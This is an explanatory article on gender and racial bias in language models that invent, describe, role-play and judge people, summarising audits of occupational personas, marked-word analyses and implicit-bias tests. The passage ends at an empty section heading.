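# Gender and Racial Bias in Language Models That Invent, Describe, Play and Judge People, and How It Is Audited

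## What bias means when a language model portrays or judges a person

A language model is a computer program that writes text; the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs. People use them to make up characters for stories, write up notes about patients, answer surveys in place of real respondents and sort job applications. Each of these tasks involves a person whose gender and race are either already given or assigned by the model as it writes. Gender and racial bias here means that the output differs systematically with those identities, in a way that somebody has grounds to object to. Most of the difficulty lies in the last condition. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that researchers working on the same task often meant different things by "bias", and that many never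 explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom.

### Where the associations come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one of the likely candidates with some randomness, and the process repeats with the longer text. Suppose someone asks for a profile of an American nurse, and "she" has a 95% probability (an invented figure) at the first pronoun. A single profile will very likely feature a woman, and nobody could call that one profile biased. But a thousand profiles will feature about 950 women, which auditors can compare with a benchmark. They therefore repeat the same request many times. For *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of their four models.

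The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in pretraining developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, and it learns general patterns from them. In post-training they refine the model, for instance by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest. Post-training makes a chatbot answer questions helpfully and avoid open insults.

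Pretraining seems to supply most of the stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 snapshots of models at successive points in their training. It recorded which sentence each snapshot rated as more probable in pairs that differ by one word, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people. In the smallest version of OLMo 2, an open model, bias towards the stereotyped sentences rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, around the time the model was acquiring basic competence in English, and changed only slightly afterwards. The bias also tended to be stronger where the stereotyped words occur together more often in the training text. This is consistent with a simple explanation, that a model learns to associate nurses with "she" in much the same way as it learns to associate grass with green.

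*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found that the parts of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 most involved in biased answers hardly changed during post-training. But both studies used small open models, and the probability of a test sentence is quite different from what a commercial chatbot writes. Post-training can change the written text. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 portrays most software developers as women, which van der Linden and colleagues link to Google's documented tuning for diversity.

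An agent is a language model set up to make choices or take steps towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the usual extra parts as a memory, tools such as a web browser, and the code that connects them to the model. Bias researchers use the word more loosely. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) tested agents that had a written identity and a single either-or choice to make. A finding about "agents" may therefore be based on one reply to one prompt.

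### Four things a model can do with a nurse called Maria

A language model invents a person when, for example, a novelist asks for a profile of a hospital nurse without saying who the nurse should be, and the model returns Maria Lopez, 34, Hispanic, a mother of two. Every identity in that profile came from the model, so an auditor studies which identities appear and how often. Van der Linden and colleagues note that models also invent people for user research and product development, where design teams plan around imaginary customers. Designers call such a customer a persona, and the word now covers any written identity, with a name, traits and a background, that a model produces or receives.

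When a model describes a person, the prompt already specifies who that person is. Suppose Maria hurts her back lifting a patient, and her doctor has a model turn rough notes into a clinical record. The prompt gives her gender, but the record can still vary in which symptoms it includes, how serious they sound, and whether it calls her "anxious" where a male colleague would be "in pain". *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of clinical decisions, lists documentation among the tasks that healthcare and nursing increasingly give to these systems.

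In what researchers call role-play, a model is prompted to act as Maria, a nurse with two children who has just received a flood warning and must leave or stay. (Li and colleagues used a similar flood scenario.) The model then makes a choice or gives an opinion in Maria's voice. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main uses as simulating survey respondents, simulating populations to test a policy or a design, and creating "digital twins" that imitate particular individuals.

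A model can also help decide whether Maria gets a job. When she applies to run a ward, the model reads her application along with her rivals' and returns a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Researchers and lawmakers have given hiring more attention than most other uses.

Real systems mix these tasks. Li and colleagues had a model write a full persona from just a label such as "female" and then had the same model play that persona, so a stereotype could enter at either step. An assistant that books Maria's flights acts for her and also judges her. Alexander and colleagues describe an assistant that picks a two-stop flight over a direct one because of an unstated guess about what that kind of user will pay.

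### Who gets hurt, and how

Blodgett and colleagues classify the papers in their survey using a distinction from earlier scholarship between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. If a screening model rejects Maria because of her name, the harm is allocational because she loses a chance at the job. If a model names every nurse it invents Maria, the harm is representational because readers get a narrower picture of who nurses are, even though no particular person immediately loses anything.

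Some representational harm is easy to miss. One example in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) is "ex-nomination", the habit of leaving the default group unnamed, so that a man is called a "politician" and a woman is called a "female politician". "Nurse" and "male nurse" follow the same pattern with the genders reversed.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harm as often leading to allocational harm. Alexander and colleagues imagine one such case, in which a city cuts back its digital outreach because the conservative residents in a simulation all preferred paper forms. Researchers have cited this link more than they have tested it. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues also maintain that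 a demeaning portrayal is harmful in itself, even if no one later loses a job because of it.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stereotyping, which is something a system does with words, from the harm those words then cause. Counting a model's stereotyped portrayals of nurses therefore measures its output but not the resulting harm.

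### What a model states and what it picks

Explicit bias is a stereotype about a group that a model states when asked directly. Implicit bias is a difference in how a model treats groups that appears in its choices but not in its statements about them. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, could show implicit bias while showing little explicit bias. On a standard set of loaded questions that gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers also gave it a shuffled list of words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. In the response they print, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

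Their score is the share of one group's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete association. The race list scores 8/8 + 8/8 − 1 = 1. On a list of school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. That list scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

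A sceptic could object that this task forces a choice between two words, so it may measure only whether the model knows a stereotype, as any fluent reader of English does. To partly address this, Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of two people, such as Julia and Ben, and then recommend which of them should run a workshop on weddings and which one on management. The decisions showed the same bias as the word lists, but less strongly.

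The word "implicit" comes from psychology, where it refers to automatic mental associations, and psychologists still disagree about what their tests of these associations measure. Applied to a model, it describes observable behaviour and doesn't imply that the software has an unconscious. The behaviour also depends on how one runs the model. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed (0.52 to 0.49).

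Any test that compares groups needs an identity cue, meaning anything in the input that signals gender or race. A label such as "a Hispanic woman" is an explicit cue. Names, pronouns and dialect are less explicit, and models can respond to them differently. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave twelve models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the speakers without mentioning race. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African Americans were all favourable when the researchers named the group, but all unfavourable when dialect was the only cue. The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs.

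Indirect cues such as names and dialect are less precise. A woman named Maria could be Mexican American, Italian or Filipino, and an auditor cannot be sure which of these a model associates with the name. Li and colleagues point out that dialect may not distinguish Asian from Native American speakers, which is one reason they gave their agents full personas instead.

### Biased compared with what?

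Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of bias as a violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. On this view, many biases are harmless. For example, a model that associates prostate cancer more with men than with women is asymmetrical but correct. Anyone who calls an output biased therefore has to say which standard it violates and why that violation is bad.

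Studies of personas and decisions mostly use four standards for bias. Gemini 2.5's portrayal of software developers is a good example to apply them to. In the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, 85% of the software developers it portrayed were women, while the real share is about 20% according to US labour statistics.

| Standard | What the auditor compares the output with | Verdict on 85% women |
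|---|---|---|
| Real population shares | Labour statistics, about 20% women | 65 points too many |
| Equal shares | An even split, 50% women | 35 points too many |
| Text written by people | The share of women among developers in comparable human writing | Depends on the writing chosen |
| Same input, identity changed | The output for a man and for a woman, all else equal | None: the request named no gender to change |

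In labour statistics, women make up 20% of software developers, 30 points below an even split, so a model can't match both. Gemini made 85% of its developers women, which matches neither. It would still pass a test that looked only for stereotype exaggeration, meaning output that enlarges an existing majority, because most real developers are men. Three of the four models in the audit gave male and female developers identical salaries, which is equal treatment but misrepresents the labour market, where men in that job earn about $14,000 a year more.

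None of the four is safe to use without thought. Labour statistics record who holds which job after a long history of unequal access, and van der Linden and colleagues treat them as a description of the workforce, not a standard for what it should be. The statistics they used also left out both non-binary people and combined categories such as Black women. An even split is harder to define for race than for two genders, because the auditor must first decide how many groups there are, and a workforce of four equal racial groups would resemble few American workplaces. On human writing, van der Linden and colleagues cite a study of news stories in which machine-written versions under-represented women and described Black people more negatively than human journalists did. Matching the journalists would be an improvement there, but still a modest aim, since models learn their stereotypes from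 human text.

If a model judges a job application differently when only the name changes from Maria to Michael, that is the most direct evidence that identity caused the difference, and such a difference is hard to justify in hiring. Role-play is less clear-cut. If women in a town really do leave earlier than men when a flood threatens, a simulation in which they don't is inaccurate. Whether the difference should stay depends on the simulation's purpose.

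But judging realism by eye is risky. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which differences between simulated groups most deserved review. In one scenario, female personas set off an outdoor siren more often than male ones when a stranger approached. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it fitted women well.

Waters and Honenberger note that common statistical tests of fairness often cannot all be met at once. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply to run Maria's ward, and that 60 of the women and 40 of the men hold the required licence (these figures are also invented). A screening model that makes no mistakes advances those 60 women and 40 men, so it fails a test of equal selection rates. To advance 50 of each, it would have to reject ten licensed women and advance ten unlicensed men.

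## Whom models invent when no identity is given

The software developer figures above come from an audit by van der Linden and colleagues. It measured which genders and races four models give to people in 41 American occupations, from truck driver to chief executive, when the prompt specifies neither. The models were GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. Their makers have since retired some of the versions tested.

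The prompt was a one-line request for a profile of someone in the given job in the United States. Each reply had to contain seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The prompt included no instruction to balance the profiles, and each request was sent in a fresh conversation, so a model couldn't follow several men with a woman to even out the results. The paper reports over 1.5 million profiles, although its stated counts per occupation multiply out to about 1.27 million. The researchers then compared each group's share of the profiles with its share of the real workforce in US labour statistics for 2023.

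### Shift and slope

A model's profiles can be compared with the labour market on a chart with one dot per occupation, where the horizontal axis is the real share of women and the vertical axis is their share of the model's profiles. If the model matched the labour market, every dot would lie on the diagonal. A model that raises women's share by ten percentage points in every job moves all the dots up equally, which is a uniform shift. A model that makes male-dominated jobs more male and female-dominated jobs more female produces a line steeper than the diagonal, which is stereotype exaggeration. A simple average of the gaps can miss this exaggeration because the underestimates of women in male-dominated jobs offset the overestimates in female-dominated ones.

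Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two effects with a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the shares:

log(m / (1 − m)) = α + β(b − b₀)

Here m is a group's share of the model's profiles, b is its real share of the occupation, and b₀ is its real share of the median occupation. At the median the last term is zero, so the intercept α alone determines the fitted share. With all four models pooled, α for women is −0.85, which converts to a share of 30%. Women make up about 36% of the median occupation, so the shift is −6 points. The paper converts β into a distance from parity, where zero means no exaggeration. For women the distance is +0.17, a mild exaggeration, so the models make electricians and truck drivers even more male than they really are, and nurses and childcare workers even more female.

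### Too many women or too few?

That shortfall of 6 points is puzzling, because the same paper describes women as "modestly overrepresented on average", and only Gemini shows a shortfall at the median occupation, of 7.6 points. GPT-4 shows a surplus there of 10.7 points, DeepSeek 9.1 and Mistral 6.9.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. A few jobs with a very large surplus of women could raise the average without changing the median, but the fitting method probably matters more. The headline estimates come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying occupations. The appendix reports ordinary regressions for each model, and in those the fitted share of women at the median is above 36% for all four (about 37% for Gemini and 46% or 47% for the others). The claim of a surplus on average is therefore reasonable, but whether the models show a surplus or a shortfall of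 women at the median depends on which regression is used.

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) also found a surplus of women when ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. All ten produced a smaller share of men than either US labour statistics or people's stereotype ratings of the jobs. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. But *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), a smaller study of stories about 25 occupations, found a gap of at most about 2% between genders and gaps of more than 10% between ethnic groups.

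The default gender can also differ between models. *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (2026) had models invent Israelis and Palestinians. Google's open model Gemma made 95.7% of its profiles female, while a GPT model made 76.9% of its profiles male.

### Variety is a separate question from accuracy

A share of women says nothing directly about how varied the output is, so van der Linden and colleagues added two measures. The top-1 share is the proportion of an occupation's profiles that fall in the most common category. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the profiles spread over the categories. For two genders, with p as the share of women, it is

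H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which runs from 0 bits, when everybody has the same gender, to 1 bit at an even split. Chefs show why auditors need to look at the majority as well. In reality 23% of American chefs are women, but all four models made most of their chefs women, with shares from 59% to 100%.

| Chefs | Women | Top-1 share | Entropy | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics | 23% | 0.77 | 0.78 bits | Men |
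| The model with the fewest women | 59% | 0.59 | 0.98 bits | Women |
| A model at 99% women | 99% | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | Women |

Most real chefs are men, so a model that makes 59% or 99% of its chefs women has the wrong majority. The model at 59% is still more evenly split by gender than the real profession, while people who asked the model at 99% for a chef would almost never see a man.

Most of the output resembled that last row. The median top-1 share for gender was 1.00 for DeepSeek and Mistral, so in a typical occupation every profile had the same gender. The median was 0.99 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Gemini. Average entropy for gender ranged from 0.15 bits in Mistral to 0.45 in Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. The models in effect assigned one gender to each job, so the shift and slope for gender mostly reflect which gender they assigned.

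The gender a model chose most often for an occupation usually matched the real majority. The two differed in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, and in 20 of those the model replaced a male majority with a female one. Three of the four models made most doctors and most chemists women. Gemini accounted for ten of the reversals, including engineers, 78% of whom it made women, compared with 15% in reality.

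This narrowness extends beyond gender. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected about 20,000 stories from language models and found that two-thirds contained at least one of the name Elias, a lighthouse, or a keeper. A model this repetitive will also reuse the same nurse, so any stereotype in its default character recurs across thousands of outputs.

The equal salaries for software developers were typical of the audit. Across the occupations with usable data, American men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median gap in invented salaries was zero in three of the four models and $750 in Gemini. This comparison is limited because it covers only occupations in which a model invented both men and women, and there were just 11 to 24 of those, depending on the model.

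### Race

The errors for race were larger. Averaged over occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers was 9 points too low. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and the share of Asian workers was 12 points too high.

Those 9 points are nearly the whole share of Black workers, who make up about 11% of the median occupation. The pooled regression implies a share of about 0.3% in the models' profiles. The few exceptions include security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4. Van der Linden and colleagues warn against reading the slope for Black workers, which is far below parity, as a reduction in stereotyping. A slope that low would normally count as one, but here it is flat only because the models generate so few Black workers.

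Housekeepers are the clearest case of exaggeration. All four models portrayed nearly all of them as Hispanic, about 48 percentage points above the real share, and Gemini did so 99.9% of the time. Gemini was otherwise the most racially varied model, with an average entropy close to that of the real workforce, so a model can be varied on average and still give nearly everyone in a particular job the same stereotyped race.

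The surplus of Asian workers comes from very large excesses in a few occupations. Mistral's share of Asian biologists was 87 percentage points too high, and DeepSeek's share of Asian librarians was 82 points too high. At the median occupation, the share of Asian workers was 3 or 4 points too low for GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Part of the White shortfall may come from how people are labeled. US statistics treat Hispanic identity as separate from race, so one worker can count as both Hispanic and White. The models could give several labels but did so for fewer than 1% of profiles. A housekeeper whom a model labels only "Hispanic" therefore isn't counted as White, even if a government survey would have counted her as both. This can't explain the largest gaps, such as Mistral's 84-point shortfall of White biologists, where Asian biologists took their place.

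The four models come from three countries but make similar errors, which suggests a common source. Van der Linden and colleagues think the most likely source is shared training text. However, they used only one prompt and acknowledge that the models might all react to its wording in the same way.

### How traits go together

A model could make exactly half its people women and still make every engineer a man. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, looked for such links in 120,000 personas from 12 OpenAI and Mistral models, the newest of them GPT-5. Their method, the Persona Brainstorm Audit, asks a model for 20 "diverse" user profiles at a time. Each profile gives a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. The audit then pairs each of the first four traits with each of the last four and computes a standard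 measure of association, Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

In this formula, n is the number of personas, and k and r are the numbers of categories in the two traits. χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the traits were unrelated. Suppose a model invents 100 women, of whom 70 are nurses and 30 are engineers, and 100 men, of whom 30 are nurses and 70 are engineers. If gender and job were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 50 people. Each count is off by 20, so χ² is 4 × 20²/50 = 32, and V is √(32/200) = 0.4. Cao and colleagues then rescale V to make it comparable across pairs of traits with different numbers of categories. A rescaled score above 1 exceeds the usual threshold for a large effect.

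GPT-4o scored best, with the lowest average over the 16 pairs (0.68), while the newer GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 averaged 0.97 and 0.95. The link between ethnicity and occupation was stronger in GPT-5 (1.37) than in GPT-4o (0.80). Gender was weakly linked to education and social class but strongly linked to occupation. The models tended to give men technical and manual jobs and women care and creative jobs. Non-binary personas had the narrowest range of jobs.

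These scores are not measured against real-world data. A model that copied the American labour market exactly would score above zero, because gender and occupation are linked there. And a model that invented hardly any Black people could score well if those few had the same spread of jobs as everyone else. The audit therefore complements a comparison with labour statistics but can't replace it.

Cao and colleagues also told models to act as experts in user-experience research, a field that uses personas like these. Neither this instruction nor a request to avoid stereotypes significantly lowered the score for any of the 16 pairs. But the test had only one score per model for each pair, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

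### Talking animals and invented colleagues

Models almost never make characters female when the characters are animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, a University of Washington study, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models finish a story in which an animal announces that it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt did not indicate its gender. The researchers used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal, and checked its results against 200 stories they had labelled by hand.

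Of the 23,800 stories, 57.2% used "it" or avoided pronouns, 40.6% made the animal male and 2.2% made it female. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at 3.8%. Mistral Medium 3.1 produced nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for the older GPT-4o.

An earlier survey gave almost the same task to 1,327 people, mostly readers of a data journalism site, and 13.4% of them wrote about a female animal. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely to do so. However, the survey used only the river setting, where the models' female share was 2.8%, which makes the ratio nearer five. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in that setting (31.6% against 39.8%). They used neutral wording more often, which reduced the female share proportionally far more than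 the male share. Among river animals with a gender, about 8% were female in the models' stories and 25% in the human ones.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that models invent a surplus of female chefs but almost no female bears because developers tuned them for stories about doctors and flight attendants and never thought about animals. The researchers had no access to the training, so this is a guess. The format of the task may also matter, since a profile with a gender field forces the model to choose a gender, whereas a three-sentence story lets it write "it".

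In some systems, one agent also invents identities for the others to work under. *Identity by Design?* (Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez et al., 2025) examines a system in which a "psychologist" agent describes a project manager, several experts and a final decision maker, using 42,045 descriptions generated with 13 models. When the psychologist had no specified gender, it described 58% of the experts as female and 33% as male.

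Results again varied widely by model. When no gender was specified, 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's descriptions were of women, while 75% of those from its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, were of men. Unexpectedly, the female share among the experts rose to 76% when the psychologist was a man and fell to 48% when the psychologist was a woman. Perhaps the models were varying the genders within the cast, which they could not do in the occupation audit because its conversations were separate.

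All these figures depend on another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which judged the gender of each description, often from style alone. If it tends to label warm descriptions as female, some of the female skew comes from its labeling rather than from the models being tested. Rampazzo and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and plan to check the labels against human ratings.

### Stars and strugglers

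The role a character plays can matter more than how often the character's group appears. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories for *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, using five 2023-generation models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2). The prompts covered learning, labour and love, and did not mention race or gender. Half of the prompts involved no power difference, such as one for a story about an American student who excels in science. The other half paired a dominant character with a subordinate one, such as a star student who mentors a struggling classmate.

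Shieh and colleagues inferred characters' race from their first names, counting each name fractionally according to how people with that name identify. In the stories without a power difference, 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and topic. The researchers divided each group's share of characters by its share of the US population to get a representation ratio. The median ratio was between about 1.25 and 1.34 for White characters and between 0.22 and 0.66 for other groups.

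Characters from those other groups appeared more often when a story included someone who needed help. In the school stories, Maria was a star student 364 times and a struggling one 13,580 times, while Sarah was a star 10,925 times and struggled 5,939 times. A second measure, the subordination ratio, is a group's share of the subordinate roles divided by its share of the dominant ones, so a value above 1 means the group is more often subordinate. For Asian women it was 0.45 in school stories and 3.75 in workplace stories, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

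Some of the published ratios run into the hundreds or thousands because names strongly associated with one group can be almost absent from dominant roles. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2025), a short version of the same research, Claude casts "Juan" as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. The direction is beyond doubt, but the exact ratio means little, since one more star student named Juan would halve it.

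This study and the occupation audit reach opposite results on White characters. The models' ages can't fully explain this, because both studies tested a version of GPT-4. Differences in the tasks and measurements could explain the reversal. One study asked for a profile with an ethnicity field, and the other asked for a story in which only a character's name indicates race. An auditor who tests only one format may misjudge the direction of the bias in the other.

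### What should a model do by default?

Shieh and colleagues count a group as omitted when it appears less often than its share of the census population would predict. This standard suits personas that stand in for real people. It is harder to apply to fiction, because some characters, such as talking animals, belong to no census population, and in portrayals of occupations a departure from it may even help. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research finding that people who don't see themselves in a profession are less likely to picture a career there, and that role models who defy a stereotype raise motivation. On that evidence, portraying more female engineers than the census would predict might do some good.

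Finkley and colleagues want models to spread genders more equally over invented characters and to include non-binary and ambiguous ones. They object to neutrality as a general policy because in their stories it mostly removed the female characters and left many of the male ones. But adding diversity can also distort when it ignores context. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of Google's image generator, which in 2024 drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Equal numbers also don't correct unequal roles, such as Maria always being the one who needs a tutor.

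The third position is that whom a model invents should depend on the purpose. Van der Linden and colleagues lean this way when they ask for evaluations that make choices about representation explicit and adjustable. A hospital planning its staffing could then ask for a realistic mix of nurses, and a publisher of children's books could ask for an even mix. But most people who ask for a nurse or a bear state no purpose, so the developer still has to pick a default.

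Builders of persona collections can sample to target proportions, but they have to do so for every trait that matters. *PersonaFactory* (2026), a bank of 743,010 invented users, is close to gender-balanced by design, with 48.9% women, 49.1% men and 2.0% non-binary people. Its members are still younger and better educated than a representative population, and more likely to be students or work in technology.

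## How models describe people whose gender or race is stated

When a prompt already says that a nurse is a Black woman, auditors can look for bias in the wording of the description, because counting nurses by race or gender would only reflect the prompt. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) introduced the method that later audits have built on. It collects many descriptions of different groups, written to the same prompts, and finds the words that distinguish one group's descriptions from the others.

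### The words that set a group apart

Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 short prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered every combination of five racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary), each in six wordings. Each model answered every prompt 15 times, for a total of 2,700 personas across both models.

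The comparison relies on the habit of naming a person's group only when it isn't the default, as in "female politician" but plain "politician" for a man. Linguists call the named group marked and the default group unmarked. For American English, Cheng and colleagues took White as the unmarked race and man as the unmarked gender. They had to choose these in advance because the method can't show which group a model treats as its default.

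Simple ratios of word counts don't work well here. If a word occurs three times in one group's personas and never in the other's, the ratio is infinite, though three occurrences could easily be luck. Cheng and colleagues used a correction that Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn published in 2008, which adds each word's count in some background text (the prior) to its count in both groups:

z = [log(a / (A − a)) − log(b / (B − b))] / √(1/a + 1/b)

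Here a is the word's count in the marked group's personas plus its count in the background text (the rest of the personas), and A is the total number of words in those two sets of text. The letters b and B are the same quantities for the unmarked group. The numerator is the difference between the word's log-odds in the two groups, and the denominator estimates how much that difference would vary by chance. A word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

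As an example with invented counts, suppose the word "resilience" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women, 5 times in 10,000 words about White people and 60 times in 50,000 words of background text. Then a is 100, b is 65, and A and B are both 60,000. The difference in log-odds is 0.43 and the denominator is 0.16, so z is about 2.7 and the word passes. The prior matters most for rare words. A word that occurs three times in the text about Black women, never in the text about White people and twice in the background text has a z of only 1.1.

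Black women differ from the default in both race and gender, so a word must pass two tests to make their list, one against White personas and one against men's personas. If "resilience" also occurred 20 times in 10,000 words about men, its z-score in the second test would be 1.5, too low to keep it on the list.

The words that distinguished descriptions of Black women included "resilience", "strength", "crown" and "coils". GPT-4 gave Asian women petite frames, almond-shaped eyes and silky hair, and it described Latina women as vibrant and curvaceous. It described Middle Eastern women as modest and wearing headscarves. The words that distinguished descriptions of nonbinary people were mostly about being nonbinary, such as "gender", "norms" and "expectations". GPT-4 gave White people fair skin, freckles and blue eyes, and it gave men beards, jawlines and an interest in sports.

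In a vocabulary of thousands of words, some will pass the threshold by chance. Cheng and colleagues therefore compared their word lists with lists from two other methods and found substantial overlap. For one of these methods, they removed pronouns and explicit mentions of race and gender from the personas, then trained a classifier, a program that learns to guess the group from the remaining text. Even without those cues, it was right about 96% of the time for GPT-4.

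### Praise can stereotype too

None of those distinctive words is negative. Sentiment analysis software, which scores a text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), gave GPT-4's personas an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93. An auditor who relied on that score would conclude that the models describe everybody favorably.

Cheng and colleagues think the positive wording is part of the problem. They cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health, and they argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship look normal. Words like "petite" and "smooth" recall Western media that portray Asian women as exotic and submissive. A single portrait of a resilient Black woman may be accurate, but they object to the pattern across many portraits, in which models repeatedly describe Black women as resilient and White men as friendly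 and casually dressed.

A list of known stereotypes doesn't catch this pattern reliably either. Cheng and colleagues tried a list of words that psychologists had collected as stereotypes of Black and White Americans. Eleven of the words, including "violent", "lazy" and "uneducated", never appeared in the models' personas. GPT-3.5's White personas even contained more of the Black stereotype words than its Black personas did, apparently because it often described people of both races as "tall" and "athletic". The list also didn't include phrases such as "melanin-infused skin".

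Some of the distinctive words looked like attempts to counter a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" distinguished only women, and "leader" and "powerful" distinguished only Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these words came from post-training, but this is a guess, because OpenAI had not published how it reduced bias in these models. Raters using a guide that OpenAI did publish had to check whether a text denigrates a protected class, and a flattering stereotype would pass that check. Cheng and colleagues don't think such words help. Calling a woman independent, when nobody says it of a man, implies that her independence is notable.

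### Invented people beside real ones

*Marked Personas* compared its output with human writing for only two races. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) centred a larger audit on that comparison. They recruited 141 people to answer six open questions about themselves, including what they do on an average day, which skills they have and which values guide them, and kept 126 participants after removing responses that looked copied or machine-written. In May 2025 they put the same questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, telling each model to be a person with a given participant's characteristics. The prompts had four levels of detail, from race alone to race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

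None of the six questions was about race, but the audit's log-odds test, with White personas as the unmarked group, found racial and cultural vocabulary throughout the models' answers.

| Group | Some words that mark the models' personas | Some words that mark people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, uplift, jazz | analytical, career, tech, friendly |
| Asian | immigrant, expectations, heritage, kimchi | math, anime, student, games |
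| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, roots | technical, science, God, design |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, elders, wisdom, land | learn, business, festival, morals |

The right-hand column also contains stereotypes, such as "math" and "anime". But only 26 of the participants were Asian, so a few anime fans could have put that word on the list. The difference in subject matter is more informative. People mostly wrote about work, study and family, while the models repeatedly wrote about ancestry and food, even when the prompt supplied an occupation and a relationship to write about.

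Narayanan Venkit and colleagues link these patterns to several representational harms, including stereotyping, exoticism, erasure and benevolent bias. Stereotyping reduces a person to symbols of the group, such as salsa or struggle. Exoticism presents those symbols as colourful and special, so the person never seems ordinary. Erasure, which other researchers call flattening, is the loss of differences between members of a group. Benevolent bias is praise that confines people to an admired role, usually that of someone who has overcome hardship. As evidence of benevolent bias, they report that the models' Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 on a sentiment scale, while Hispanic participants' descriptions of themselves averaged 0.48.

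The models were more positive than the participants and used fancier vocabulary for every racial group, including White people, so much of the gap is a difference in style between a chatbot and a person filling in a paid survey. The evidence for erasure is better because it compares the models' output for different groups. The audit measured variety as the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers from the same group. When the prompt gave only a race, White personas scored 1.68, Black ones 1.39, Hispanic ones 1.19, and Asian and American Indian ones about 1.1. The models' White personas were more varied even though a prompt containing only "White" gives no more information than one containing only "Asian". People's own answers scored between 1.86 and 1.97 in all five groups.

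### Abstract wording and personality

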